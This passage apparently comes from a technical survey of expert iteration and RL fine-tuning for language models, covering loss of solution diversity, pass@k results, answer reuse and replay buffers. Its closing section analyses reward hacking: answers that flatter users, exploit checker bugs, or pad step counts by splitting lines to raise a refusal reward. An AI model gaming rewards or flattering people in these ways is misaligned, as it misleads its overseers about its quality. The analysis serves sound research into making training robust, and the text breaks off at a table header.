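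Expert iteration has the same imbalance if it keeps every correct answer. Softmax resampling reduces it, but most questions still become easy as the model improves.

Training on one question can also reduce success on another. For example, strategy A might solve 80% of questions and strategy B the other 20%, while the model cannot tell which one a question needs. If it uses each strategy half the time, pass@1 is 50% and pass@16 is almost 100%. If training makes it use A 99% of the time, pass@1 rises to 79% but pass@16 falls to 83%.

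Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, proves a general version. If each strategy is the only way to solve some questions, every increase in the average pass rate lowers the pass rate on at least one question. A separate policy for each question would avoid this loss. Real models are somewhere in between, since they can learn which strategies suit which questions. Assuming a fixed list of strategies, Liu also concludes that reinforcement learning cannot widen the range of problems a model can solve. This conclusion does not cover training that creates a new strategy.

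### Measuring the loss of variety

Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *B-STaR*, tracked this decline in a form of expert iteration. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on MATH solutions, then ran nine rounds, sampling 32 answers per question at temperature 1.0 and keeping only the correct ones. The share of distinct equations among the model's correct answers fell sharply. Pass@32 rose at first, then fell to 57.2%, below the 60.8% of a model trained only on the supplied solutions. Single-attempt accuracy, however, rose from 17.0% to 23.0%. Adding a reward model that scored each reasoning step kept pass@32 at 62.6%.

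Their method, B-STaR, adjusts the sampling temperature T and the reward threshold for keeping answers before every round. It tries different settings on 600 training questions and picks those with the highest average balance score:

min(n′/n\*, 1) × n′/n

Here n is the number of answers kept for a question, n′ is the number of those that are both correct and distinct, and n\* is a target. If the target is 4, two distinct correct answers score 0.5, while eight answers, six of them correct and distinct, score 0.75. The cap at 1 stops easy questions from dominating the score.

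B-STaR raised the sampling temperature T from 0.5 in the first round to 1.1 in the fifth and mostly kept it there, while slightly loosening the threshold. On MATH, it reached 67.2% Pass@32 and 27.8% single-attempt accuracy. Adjusting only T gave 25.0% single-attempt accuracy, adjusting only the threshold gave 24.6%, and fixing both gave 23.2%. The benefit was smaller on the stronger Llama-3.1-8B, where B-STaR led the next-best method by 0.8 to 1.4 points on four benchmarks.

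*RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* (Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues, 2026) counted distinct solutions by sampling 256 answers to each problem and grouping those with similar text. The table gives the average number of groups per problem for 1.5-billion-parameter models on AMC23, a set of competition maths problems, and 7-billion-parameter models on the programming benchmark HumanEval.

| Training | AMC23, correct | AMC23, wrong | HumanEval, correct | HumanEval, wrong |
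|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.1 | 52.3 | 23.6 | 54.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 8.0 | 21.0 | 5.8 | 4.6 |
| SFT on a stronger model's solutions | 26.4 | 36.1 | 48.9 | 8.4 |
| That SFT, then reinforcement learning | 16.8 | 7.6 | 26.6 | 3.5 |

Reinforcement learning made correct answers more common but reduced the number of distinct correct solutions, which is strong evidence of narrowing. On another benchmark, AIME24, the number did not fall when reinforcement learning followed SFT. The increase from SFT is harder to interpret, because more correct answers naturally form more groups, and solutions that use the same method can be counted as different when their wording differs. SFT also trained the model on a teacher's solutions, so the increase does not show that a model gains variety by imitating its own.

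### Does reinforcement learning expand what a model can solve?

This narrowing is central to a dispute over whether reinforcement learning teaches new abilities or only makes a model's existing solutions easier to sample. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared trained models with their starting models in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better when given a few attempts per problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the starting models caught up and usually overtook them. On one maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter starting model led its trained version by about 9 points with 128 attempts per problem.

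Longer training widened the gap. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B on 821 competition problems that were not in its training data.

| GRPO training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The starting model solved 23 of the 30 AIME24 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19, all among those 23. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the gap. Yue and colleagues read solutions to 25 very hard GSM8K problems and found sound reasoning on 24 from the starting model and 23 from the trained one. Reduced randomness does not fully explain the gap either, since the trained model remained behind at large k when they raised its temperature to match the starting model's entropy.

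Yang (2026) questions how often these crossovers are real. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* tested nine public models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used, at token limits of 3,000 to 16,000. Only one crossover reached statistical significance, and it did so barely and did not survive a correction for multiple comparisons. Token limits can also distort the results, because starting models often reach the limit before they finish. Yang therefore ran a cleaner test with 1,060 new competition problems, 128 attempts at each and a limit of 32,000 tokens. The table shows each trained model's lead over its starting model in percentage points.

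| Trained model | Lead at k = 1 | Lead at k = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 7.6 | −2.0 |
| ProRL-1.5B | 11.4 | −2.1 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 5.3 | 0.8 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 3.7 | −0.1 |

The losses were statistically significant for the two smaller models but not for the larger ones, and they came from a small minority of problems. For example, the smaller models' shared starting model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, ProRL solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other. Trained models got stuck on a repeated wrong answer for about 2–3% of the problems that their starting model could solve, but they improved on most other hard problems.

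Yang also trained four versions of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO and tested them on 3,000 new problems. All four fell behind the starting model at around k = 200 and stayed behind up to k = 4,096. A version trained with SFT stayed ahead throughout, so imitation doesn't always narrow a model, though the effect depends heavily on whose solutions it imitates.

*Steepest Paths First* (2026) traces much of the disagreement between earlier studies to how they tested the starting model. In one comparison, reinforcement learning added 36 points at k = 192, counting only answers with sound reasoning, but the starting model was tested with its thinking mode off. With that mode on and 16,000 tokens allowed, the starting model came close to the trained one.

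Chen and colleagues accept that pass@256 falls but dispute the conclusion that the model learns nothing new. They found that some problems the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training. Later, a larger number of other problems became unsolvable, which hid this gain. But a problem with a pass rate of 0.1% goes unsolved in 256 attempts 77% of the time, so training may have made some of these solutions more common rather than created them.

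*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) uses a shorter test, counting a gain as new knowledge only if the starting model completes all eight attempts and gets every one wrong. Even so, such gains were rare, and most of the improvement came from finishing within the token limit and answering more reliably. The pattern is similar for factual questions. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that trained models had a large lead up to 64 attempts, but that the lead narrowed towards 256.

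Reinforcement learning on a model's own answers seems mostly to make existing solutions easier to sample. The model learns to solve some new problems, but often loses the ability to solve at least as many others. The large gains reported in 2026 at high k (many attempts per problem) mostly come from methods that change which questions the model trains on or add solutions from a teacher.

### Remedies that slow the loss

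Sampling more answers makes it less likely that a rare solution is missed, but in practice this has not been enough to keep exploration from fading. When Yue and colleagues raised the number of answers per training question from 8 to 32, pass@k improved slightly, but the starting model still scored higher at large k. Yang's GRPO runs with groups of 4, 8 or 16 answers fell below the starting model at about the same point. Extra samples are probably most useful on hard questions, where each round has few correct answers to learn from.

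Removing duplicates can protect rare solutions that the model did sample. If 12 correct answers use the same algebra and one uses a diagram, keeping one of each raises the diagram's share from 8% to 50%. But the procedure has to recognise when differently worded answers use the same method. Havrilla and colleagues removed duplicates in their expert iteration experiments, and pass@96 still levelled off early.

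Capping the number of answers per question, as ReST-EM does, reduces the influence of easy questions. Chen and colleagues tested a stricter rule that skips a question if at least 6 of its 8 answers are correct. They added this rule to a policy-gradient method that gives correct answers less weight than wrong ones. They also tried stopping after 5 passes instead of 20.

| Training | OlympiadBench, pass@1 | OlympiadBench, pass@256 | Minerva, pass@1 | Minerva, pass@256 |
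|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 78.5% | 24.4% | 80.9% |
| 20 passes, all questions | 38.5% | 73.7% | 38.9% | 77.9% |
| 5 passes, all questions | 36.3% | 77.4% | 36.0% | 79.4% |
| 20 passes, easy questions skipped | 37.9% | 77.2% | 35.0% | 80.8% |

Both changes prevented most of the fall in pass@256 but lowered single-attempt accuracy somewhat. Either would be simple to use in expert iteration, since the sampled answers already show which questions are easy.

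Restarting from the base model each round limits how much the losses accumulate. If fine-tuning on data that lacks a particular solution halves the model's chance of producing it, three rounds of continued training cut that chance from 5% to 0.6%, while restarting leaves it at 2.5%. The results of Zeng and colleagues are less clear. On MATH, ReST-EM, which restarts each round, had a pass@32 of 60.0%, compared with 57.2% for the version that continued from the latest model. With the step-scoring reward model, the figures were almost equal, at 62.8% and 62.6%. The methods also differed in how often they drew new samples.

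Weighting answers by the model's uncertainty can also slow the loss of exploration. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models with Intrinsic Exploration*, Sun, Guo and colleagues (2025) found that training on questions whose wording the model finds predictable speeds up early progress but causes entropy to collapse. Their method moves gradually to less predictable questions and multiplies each answer's update by its entropy relative to the batch average. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it matched the accuracy of training on randomly chosen questions while using 40% fewer sampled answers. They measured only single-attempt accuracy, so the benefit with many attempts per question (large k) is uncertain.

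Yue and colleagues found that a small KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from its starting point, left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) instead preserves solutions to questions that the starting model can solve only with many attempts, but does not add new solutions.

### Remedies that bring solutions back

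Adding a novelty bonus to a rare solution's reward can make the solution more common again. This is a form of intrinsic motivation, which *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) includes among the main approaches to exploration. In softmax resampling, a bonus b multiplies an answer's weight by exp(b/τ), so a bonus of 0.35 doubles the weight at τ = 0.5. The solution's share then tends to grow instead of drifting, but only if the solution still appears in the samples. Raising T can help it appear, which may be why B-STaR ended with a higher pass@32 than it started with.

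Training against wrong answers can also bring back solutions that the model has stopped sampling, because it moves probability from the wrong answers to other solutions. When Chen and colleagues trained only on questions where all 8 sampled answers were wrong, pass@256 rose above the starting model's on two benchmarks. Their full method, which gives most weight to such questions, kept pass@256 at 78.5% on OlympiadBench and raised it from 53.3% to 63.3% on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. Its pass@1 on OlympiadBench was 37.1%, below GRPO's 39.6%. Expert iteration cannot use this approach directly, because SFT cannot train against an answer.

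The most direct way to add missing solutions is to get them from outside the model. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions had a much higher pass@k than its starting model at every k they tested. A few solutions may be enough. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained models in three rounds. In each round, the model first attempted every training problem 256 times. They then fine-tuned it on teacher solutions to 20 problems at or just beyond its limit and continued with GRPO. Across five models, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The size of the gain is uncertain because two of the three benchmarks had only 30 problems each.

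*Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) reports a similar gain from teacher guidance on unsolved problems. GRPO raised Qwen3-1.7B's pass@256 on 90 AIME problems from 57.8% to 60.0%, a gain of two problems, while training with the guidance raised it from 57.8% to 70.0%, a gain of eleven.

Interleaved fine-tuning adds demonstrations only for questions the model fails. In *Learning What Reinforcement Learning Can't*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B mainly by reinforcement learning. Whenever all 8 of the model's answers to a question were wrong, their method, ReLIFT, added a correct DeepSeek-R1 solution to a buffer. Each time the buffer filled, the model was trained on its contents for one step of supervised fine-tuning (SFT). ReLIFT averaged 51.1% accuracy on six benchmarks, compared with 45.5% for reinforcement learning alone and 48.9% for SFT alone, and used only 13% as many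 demonstrations as SFT. They did not report pass@k at large k, but in a separate experiment SFT improved accuracy more than reinforcement learning did on questions that the starting model had answered wrong all 8 times.

Auto-CEI could use outside solutions in the same way for questions whose 16 answers are all wrong. It would make sense to use them only for those questions, because Ma and colleagues also found that SFT on the teacher's solutions made the model fail some easy questions it had solved before.

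## Can sampled answers be used again?

Sampled answers can often be used more than once, mainly to save the time it takes to generate new ones. In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (Tian, Xie and Wei, 2026), generating answers took between 37% and 67% of the training time for five models trained with standard GRPO. Generation can be slower still for agents that run programs. *Prosperity Before Collapse* (Zheng, Zhao and Chen, 2026) describes software-engineering tasks where generating even a small batch can take more than 100 minutes.

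Softmax resampling leaves out many of the model's answers. If 4 of 16 answers are correct and τ = 0.5, resampling 16 times yields only about 8 different answers on average.

### Joining the originals to the redraws

Auto-CEI's joining step is the simplest kind of reuse. It adds the K original answers to N redrawn ones. Each redraw picks answer i with probability w_i, its softmax weight, so N redraws contain N·w_i copies of it on average. The original adds one more, which gives an expected count of

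1 + N·w_i

Every answer therefore stays in the training set unless a later step deletes it. The extra copy matters most for answers with low weights, so joining the originals with the redraws weakens the effect of τ. The table shows this for 16 originals, 4 of them correct, and 16 redraws, before any deletion.

| τ | Copies of each correct answer | Copies of each wrong answer | Ratio | Ratio without joining |
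|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | about 22,000 |
| 0.5 | 3.8 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 7.4 |
| 1 | 2.9 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 2.7 |

If the redrawn answers are used alone, the ratio grows without limit as τ falls. Joining them with the originals keeps it from exceeding 1 + N/m, where m is the number of answers that share the highest reward. Here the limit is 5, the ratio that redrawing alone would give at τ = 0.62. More redraws raise the ratio because the originals become a smaller share of the joined set. At τ = 0.5, 64 redraws would raise it from 2.8 to 4.9.

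Auto-CEI deletes wrong answers, so joining mainly changes the balance between correct answers and refusals. In the earlier 16-answer example at τ = 0.4, a correct answer has 3.5 times the weight of a long refusal but ends up with only 2.1 times as many copies.

### Weighting the loss instead of making copies

Training can get the same average effect without any redrawing, by multiplying each original answer's loss by its expected count:

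−Σ (1 + N·w_i) log π(y_i|x)

Dropping the 1 gives the pure softmax version. Either way, the model processes 16 answers per pass instead of the 32 in a joined set, and chance no longer affects how much each one counts. In the example at τ = 0.5, a given correct answer appears 2.8 times on average in 16 redraws, with a standard deviation of 1.5, and is missing 4% of the time. Weighting also slows the loss of variety between rounds.

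Redrawing works with any fine-tuning program and saves computation when a few answers hold nearly all the weight. It also spreads a favoured answer's influence over several updates, instead of putting it all into one as a large weight does. A compromise is to guarantee each answer as many copies as the whole-number part of N·w_i and draw only the remaining copies at random. Each correct answer in this example then appears at least twice.

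### How many passes over the same answers?

A model can also train on the same batch of answers several times. The softmax weights depend only on the rewards, so they stay the same as the model changes. The closest evidence that this helps comes from diffusion language models, which refine many tokens at once instead of writing them in order. *Enhancing Reasoning for Diffusion LLMs via Distribution Matching Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a method whose weights also don't depend on the model's current state. Training remained largely stable with 24 updates on each batch of answers.

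However, a stable loss does not prevent overfitting. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model on the GSM8K solutions and stopped when the loss on held-out problems began to rise, slightly after the second pass. A little overfitting may be acceptable if reinforcement learning comes next. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning*, got the best final results by switching to reinforcement learning when fine-tuning had levelled off or begun to overfit mildly.

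Smaller batches also allow more updates. Tian and colleagues sampled 8 answers to each problem in a large maths dataset and trained only on those. With 32 problems per update, the model was updated 1,259 times and averaged 44.2% on five benchmarks. With 256, it was updated 157 times and averaged 41.9%. A higher learning rate might have closed part of the gap.

### Keeping answers from earlier rounds

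In the Hex experiments, keeping every old move helped slightly. Uesato and colleagues also kept old data when they trained language models in 2022. In each round, their model wrote 96 solutions per problem. In the version that selected by final answer alone, they added one randomly chosen correct solution per problem to a training set that grew each round.

The researchers kept solutions from earlier rounds only when the starting model had already trained on human solutions. In other runs, the starting model had seen only five worked examples in its prompt. Its early solutions often reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, so the researchers discarded them after each round to keep later models from imitating that reasoning. They did not test either choice against its alternative.

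Old answers can also slow improvement. In the earlier example with exact fitting and τ = 0.5, three rounds raised the pass rate from 20% to 99%. If each round trains on equal shares of all the redraws so far, the pass rate reaches only 85%, because a third of the data still comes from the first round. Deleting wrong answers prevents this slowdown, but it doesn't remove correct answers reached through faulty reasoning. Keeping old answers also has a benefit, because a rare solution from the first round stays in the training set even if later samples miss it.

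### Rising thresholds on one set of samples

Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, separated sampling from training more completely. ReST begins with a "Grow" step, in which the model writes many answers and a reward model scores them. Several "Improve" steps follow, each of which fine-tunes the model on the answers above a higher threshold:

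```
repeat:
    Grow: sample many answers from the current model and score them
    for threshold in 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95, 0.99:
        Improve: fine-tune on the stored answers that score above it
```

The number of Improve steps varied by task, and shorter runs skipped the lower thresholds. Raising the threshold leaves fewer but better answers, and models quickly overfit small datasets. ReST therefore continues training from the previous step's weights at a lower learning rate.

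On German-to-English translation, the supervised model's average reward was 70.9 out of 100. Training on all the samples from one Grow step raised it to 71.9, and four Improve steps on those same samples raised it to 77.8. A second Grow step, which doubled the number of samples, and three more Improve steps raised it to 83.1. Most of the first round's gain therefore came from reusing stored answers, but adding new ones also helped. The reward model that filtered the samples also produced these scores, so they may overstate how much the translations improved. However, human raters also preferred ReST's output to the supervised model's.

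Softmax resampling could imitate raising the reward threshold at each Improve step by redrawing from the same scored answers at a lower τ each time. That makes sense only for graded rewards. Singh and colleagues point out that if rewards are 0 or 1, every threshold between them selects the same answers, so further Improve steps only repeat training on the same data.

### The importance ratio

Suppose an older model, μ, wrote the stored answers, and we want an average under the current model, π. For any quantity f(y),

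```
Σ π(y) f(y)  =  Σ μ(y) × [π(y) / μ(y)] × f(y)
```

The right-hand side is an average over the old model's answers, with each answer weighted by the importance ratio π(y)/μ(y). If the current model is twice as likely as the old one to write an answer, that answer counts double. For softmax resampling, the corrected weight is proportional to exp(r_i/τ) × π(y_i|x)/μ(y_i|x).

An answer's ratio is the product of its token ratios, as with the correction for sampling temperature. The table shows this ratio when the current model gives every token slightly more probability than the old model did.

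| Difference per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1 | 2.7 | about 22,000 |
| 1% | 2.7 | about 21,000 | about 10^43 |

In practice some tokens become more likely and others less, so the differences partly cancel, but the ratios of long answers still vary widely.

Truncation limits this by capping the ratio. With a cap of 1, an answer with a ratio of 21,000 counts once. PPO, GRPO and RAFT++ instead clip each token's ratio, usually to between 0.8 and 1.2. In a well-rewarded answer, training stops raising a token's probability once it exceeds 1.2 times what it was when the model wrote the answer. In a poorly rewarded answer, training stops lowering a token's probability once it falls below 0.8 times that original value. Both techniques make training more stable, but the average no longer exactly matches the current model's.

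Expert iteration can also omit the ratio. Fine-tuning then moves the model towards a tilted version of the older model, which is still a well-defined target. Progress is slower, though, because the tilt doesn't build on what the model has learned since the answers were sampled.

### How old can the answers be?

Most evidence on training with old answers comes from experiments with GRPO. Zheng and colleagues delayed every answer by 256 model updates and used each only once, which separates the effect of age from the effect of repetition. The table gives average accuracy on eight maths benchmarks. "Fresh" answers were at most three updates old.

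| Model | GRPO, fresh | GRPO, 256 updates old | M2PO, 256 updates old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.2% | 22.5% | 25.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.3% | 45.7% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 33.0% | 30.4% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.7% | 40.1% | 51.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.6% | 46.7% | 55.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 51.6% | 47.0% | 52.6% |

GRPO lost 2.6 to 10.6 points, which Zheng and colleagues attribute mainly to clipping. On the largest model, the share of clipped tokens rose from 0.05% to 1.22%. The clipped tokens were mostly ones where the model was unsure what to write, such as words that begin a new step of reasoning. Without clipping, training on the old answers sometimes kept pace with training on fresh ones for a while, then collapsed.

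M2PO measures how far the token ratios in a batch are from 1, using the average of their squared logarithms. It leaves out the most extreme tokens until this average falls to 0.04. M2PO with old answers did about as well as GRPO with fresh ones, or better. But the comparison changes both the clipping rule and the age of the answers, so M2PO might do better with fresh answers too.

Tian and colleagues used even older answers, up to 1,023 updates old. Their method, μ-GRPO, stopped to generate answers only four times in 4,096 updates, while standard GRPO did so 1,024 times. GRPO lost 4 to 9 points when it also stopped only four times. μ-GRPO matched or beat GRPO on its standard schedule on four of five models and fell 2.1 points behind on Qwen3-8B. It cut total training time by a factor of about 1.5 on average.

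μ-GRPO widens the clipping range to between 0 and 5, and ignores any below-average answer containing a token that has become extremely unlikely. Tian and colleagues chose this rule after tracing the collapse to such answers. GRPO's token ratios don't account for how unlikely the current model is to reach a given point in the answer. If an early token has a ratio of 0.0001 and a later one has 0.9, GRPO still pushes the later one down at nearly full strength. Ignoring only the extremely unlikely tokens did not prevent the collapse, but ignoring the tokens after them did.

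On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, μ-GRPO scored 47.3% when it generated new answers every 512 updates, 48.0% at 1,024, 46.1% at 2,048 and 45.7% when all the answers came from the starting model. Generating new answers every 512 or 1,024 updates raised the score by about two points over using only the starting model's answers. Both teams report the score from each run's best checkpoint on the test benchmarks, which hides any later decline.

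Much smaller delays can also do harm. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) compared 4, 8 and 16 updates per batch of answers. For all three policy-gradient methods tested, accuracy after 1,600 updates was lower with 16 updates per batch than with 4. *BAPO* (2025) found that older answers made entropy fall faster under GRPO, so reuse can also speed up the loss of exploration.

How old sampled answers can safely be depends on how far each update moves the model. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained two small Llama models at different learning rates, replacing the model that generated answers with the latest version every 8, 16 or 32 updates. Doubling this interval roughly halved the highest stable learning rate. At a rate of 10⁻⁷, training was stable with an interval of 16 but collapsed after 320 updates with an interval of 32.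 At 8 × 10⁻⁸, the larger model ran for about 1,400 updates with an interval of 32 without collapsing. Some of the unstable runs improved at first, so early progress does not show that the answers are fresh enough.

The age limit for reusing sampled answers varies between experiments. Song and colleagues saw training collapse at an interval of only 8 updates with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. In experiments by Zheng and colleagues, GRPO lost accuracy at an interval of 256 updates, but training continued.

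Expert iteration already uses old answers by these standards. With 7,500 questions, 16 examples each, two passes and batches of 128, a round takes 1,875 updates, all on answers written before the round began. Expert iteration probably tolerates this better than GRPO because it has no negative weights, and Tian and colleagues traced the collapse they diagnosed to negative weights.

### Replay buffers

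A replay buffer stores answers so that later training steps can mix them with new ones. In *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each entry holds the full exchange, its reward, the step at which the model wrote it, and the token probabilities at that time, which are needed to compute the importance ratio. An entry's priority fades with age, and a full buffer drops the lowest-priority entry first. *ReFlow* (2026) is stricter and allows only answers from a set number of recent steps to be reused.

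Some methods use answers from a buffer in place of some new ones, and others use them in addition to new ones. *Improving Data Efficiency for LLM Reinforcement Fine-tuning Through Difficulty-targeted Online Data Selection* (2025) generates only part of each batch and fills the rest from the buffer, which reduces the compute needed for each step. *Efficient RL Training for LLMs with Experience Replay* argues that training only on fresh answers is wasteful when generation takes a lot of compute, and reports large compute savings with little or no loss of accuracy.

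Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, instead kept every new answer and added half as many old ones. Their buffer favours answers whose rewards differed most from the rest of their group. For instance, one correct answer among eight has an advantage of 2.65, while each of the seven wrong ones has −0.38. An age limit of ten training steps for old answers worked best.

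Average accuracy on five maths benchmarks rose by 0.6 points for models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters and by 1.7 points for one with 4 billion. The last gain is uncertain because repeated runs of the method had a standard deviation of 2.3 points. With several attempts per problem, the largest model's success rate rose more clearly, from 42.0% to 48.9%. With two simpler buffers, which drew whole batches from a single pool of old and new answers, that model had lower average accuracy than with GRPO. For softmax resampling, this suggests adding old answers to a full set of new ones.

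*RLEP* (2025) stored correct answers from a model that had trained for 400 steps, then added two of them to every 16 new answers in a second training run. Peak accuracy rose from 38.2% to 39.9% on AIME 2024 and from 19.8% to 22.3% on AIME 2025. The method used more computation in total because the stored answers came from an earlier training run. Replaying failed answers as well brought no measurable gain.

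*Buffer Matters* (Wan and colleagues, 2026) reuses good answers and also has the model retry questions that were hard for earlier versions of it. The abstract reports an average improvement of 12.5% over GRPO from both changes together, so this figure doesn't show how much the stored answers contributed.

### What failed answers can teach

Expert iteration usually discards wrong answers, although they are most of what the model writes on hard questions. They can instead be used to train a verifier, a model that predicts whether an answer is correct. Uesato and colleagues trained one on 96 answers per problem. When the fine-tuned model wrote 96 answers to each test problem, a majority vote was wrong 22.3% of the time. Weighting the votes by the verifier's predictions reduced this to 14.8%.

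A verifier learns to recognize the mistakes of the model that supplied its training data, and a later model may make different ones. Uesato and colleagues retrained their verifier every round in the runs that started from a prompted model. In the other runs they kept it fixed, because retraining had made little difference in early tests.

Wrong answers can also be paired with correct ones to form preference pairs for DPO. These pairs teach the model what separates a better answer from a worse one, but the DPO objective depends only on the probability of the correct answer relative to the wrong one. If the correct answer falls from 10% to 5% and the wrong one from 10% to 1%, the objective improves even though the model now gives the correct answer half as often. Questions with no correct sampled answer provide no such pairs.

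A third use is to relabel wrong answers as refusals, as R-Tuning does. This teaches the model which questions it tends to fail, but not how to solve them. If the model solves a question in 4 of 16 samples and every failure becomes a refusal, three-quarters of the examples for that question teach it to refuse something it can sometimes solve. The labels also go out of date as the model improves, so it makes little sense to keep them between rounds.

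Finally, training can give wrong answers a negative weight. With fresh samples, the effect partly limits itself, because the model rarely produces an answer again once it has become unlikely. But a stored answer keeps being reused, and each reuse lowers its probability further. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) prevent this with TOPR, the method introduced in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*. TOPR trains on correct answers exactly as SFT does, but multiplies the update from each wrong answer by the importance ratio, capped at 1. When a wrong answer is a tenth as likely as when it was sampled, its update has a tenth of the original weight.

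"Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE" (TOPR) tested this by training Llama 3 8B for one pass over 16 stored answers per GSM8K question. Plain REINFORCE improved at first, but by the end most of its output was malformed. PPO stopped improving because most answers soon fell outside its clipping range. DPO did better, but TOPR clearly outperformed both DPO and training on correct answers alone.

Accuracy peaked when correct answers had about 10–20% of the total weight, and it fell markedly above 50%. This share can differ from the proportion of correct examples. With equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, weights of 0.2 and −1.8 put 10% of the total on the correct ones. In later experiments with several rounds, Le Roux and colleagues kept one correct answer per problem and filled the rest of the training set with wrong ones. This raised GSM8K accuracy to 79.6%, compared with 75.4% for random selection.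 It helped less in the early rounds on MATH, where correct answers were scarce.

TOPR may not work on very old answers. Zheng and colleagues tried it and three other methods on answers 256 updates old, and most of the four broke down early in training.

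## What happens when the reward is wrong?

Softmax resampling copies high-scoring answers whole, including features that nobody meant to reward. If long answers, flattering answers or answers that exploit a bug in the checker tend to score high, the training set will contain more of them.

To work out how much more, give each answer i a number z_i for the trait in question, such as 1 if it flatters the user and 0 if it doesn't. The trait's average among the K sampled answers is Σ z_i/K. Its expected average in the redrawn set is Σ w_i z_i, where w_i are the softmax weights, so redrawing changes it by

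Σ (w_i − 1/K) z_i

This is K times the covariance between the weights and the trait. Biologists use the same relation, the Price equation, for traits under natural selection. The formula has no term for why a score is high. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models an agent whose copies survive when their environment rewards them. Selection in that model also depends on how often an action earns a reward, not on the criteria for giving it.

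Auto-CEI's reward for refusals has this weakness because it rises with a crude count of reasoning steps. In the earlier example, a refusal after 7 steps gets a reward of −0.5. Where the program counts full stops followed by line breaks, splitting each step over two lines would double the count to 14 and raise the reward to about 0.63 without improving the reasoning. At τ = 0.4, the refusal would then have 17 times the weight.

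### Right answers from faulty reasoning

A checker that looks only at the final answer gives the same reward to a sound solution and a lucky one. Suppose a small model has to simplify 16/64. It can divide the top and bottom by 16, or it can cross out the two sixes, which is invalid but also gives 1/4. The table shows 16 attempts, each with a reward of 1 or 0.

| | Answers written | Share of answers | Share of redraws, τ = 0.5 |
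|---|---|---|---|
| Divides by 16, correct | 4 | 25% | 54% |
| Crosses out the sixes, correct | 2 | 12.5% | 27% |
| Wrong | 10 | 62.5% | 18% |

Each correct answer has a weight of 0.136, so the share of solutions that cross out digits rises by 2 × (0.136 − 0.0625), or about 15 percentage points. Among the correct answers, sound solutions outnumber faulty ones two to one at every τ, so deleting the wrong answers leaves a training set in which a third of the solutions use a false rule.

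Training on other questions can correct this. Crossing out the sevens in 17/74 also gives 1/4, which is wrong. On most fractions the trick fails and gets no reward, so its covariance with the weights is negative. A faulty method spreads when it works about as often as the alternatives over the whole training set, which is more likely when the set is narrow.

### When the score is noisy

Learned reward models and language-model judges give graded scores with errors in them. Let an answer's score be r = q + e, where q is its true quality and e is the scoring error. Suppose that the two are independent and normally distributed, with variances s² and σ². The weight then splits into exp(q/τ) × exp(e/τ), so the tilt acts on each part separately. For quality with mean m, completing the square gives

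exp(−(q − m)²/(2s²)) × exp(q/τ) ∝ exp(−(q − m − s²/τ)²/(2s²))

This is a normal distribution with the same variance and a mean higher by s²/τ. By the same steps, the average error rises by σ²/τ.

If s = 1 and σ = 2, a tilt at τ = 4 raises quality by 0.25 and error by 1. At τ = 2 the increases are 0.5 and 2. Lowering τ increases both in the same proportion, so only a fifth of any rise in the score comes from better quality. The same fraction holds for small samples, although the formulas overstate the effect of a low τ there. Always taking the highest-scoring of 16 answers would raise the score by about 3.9 on average and quality by about 0.8.

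Quality never falls in this model, however low τ goes, but noise makes the improvement smaller. For the same KL divergence, the noisy scorer brings 45% of the improvement that a perfect one would.

Random and consistent errors in the reward have different effects. A judge whose scores vary from one reading to the next sometimes overrates an answer by chance, but that error doesn't carry over to similar answers in the next round. A judge that consistently overrates confident wording does so every round, so the model can learn to write that way. Scoring the selected answers a second time distinguishes the two errors, because the average score drops if random error inflated it, while the effect of a consistent bias remains.

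### Rare answers with very large errors

Large errors are extremely rare when the error e is normally distributed. If the error has a heavier tail, one badly overrated answer can receive most of the weight. When the tail falls off more slowly than an exponential, the average of exp(e/τ) is infinite and the tilted distribution does not exist.

A rare exploit does similar damage. Suppose the scorer is accurate on 99% of answers, whose quality has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The other 1% exploit a flaw in the scorer. They all have a true quality of −2 and a score of 4. With unlimited samples, one round gives these results:

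| τ | Exploits in redrawn set | Average score | Average true quality |
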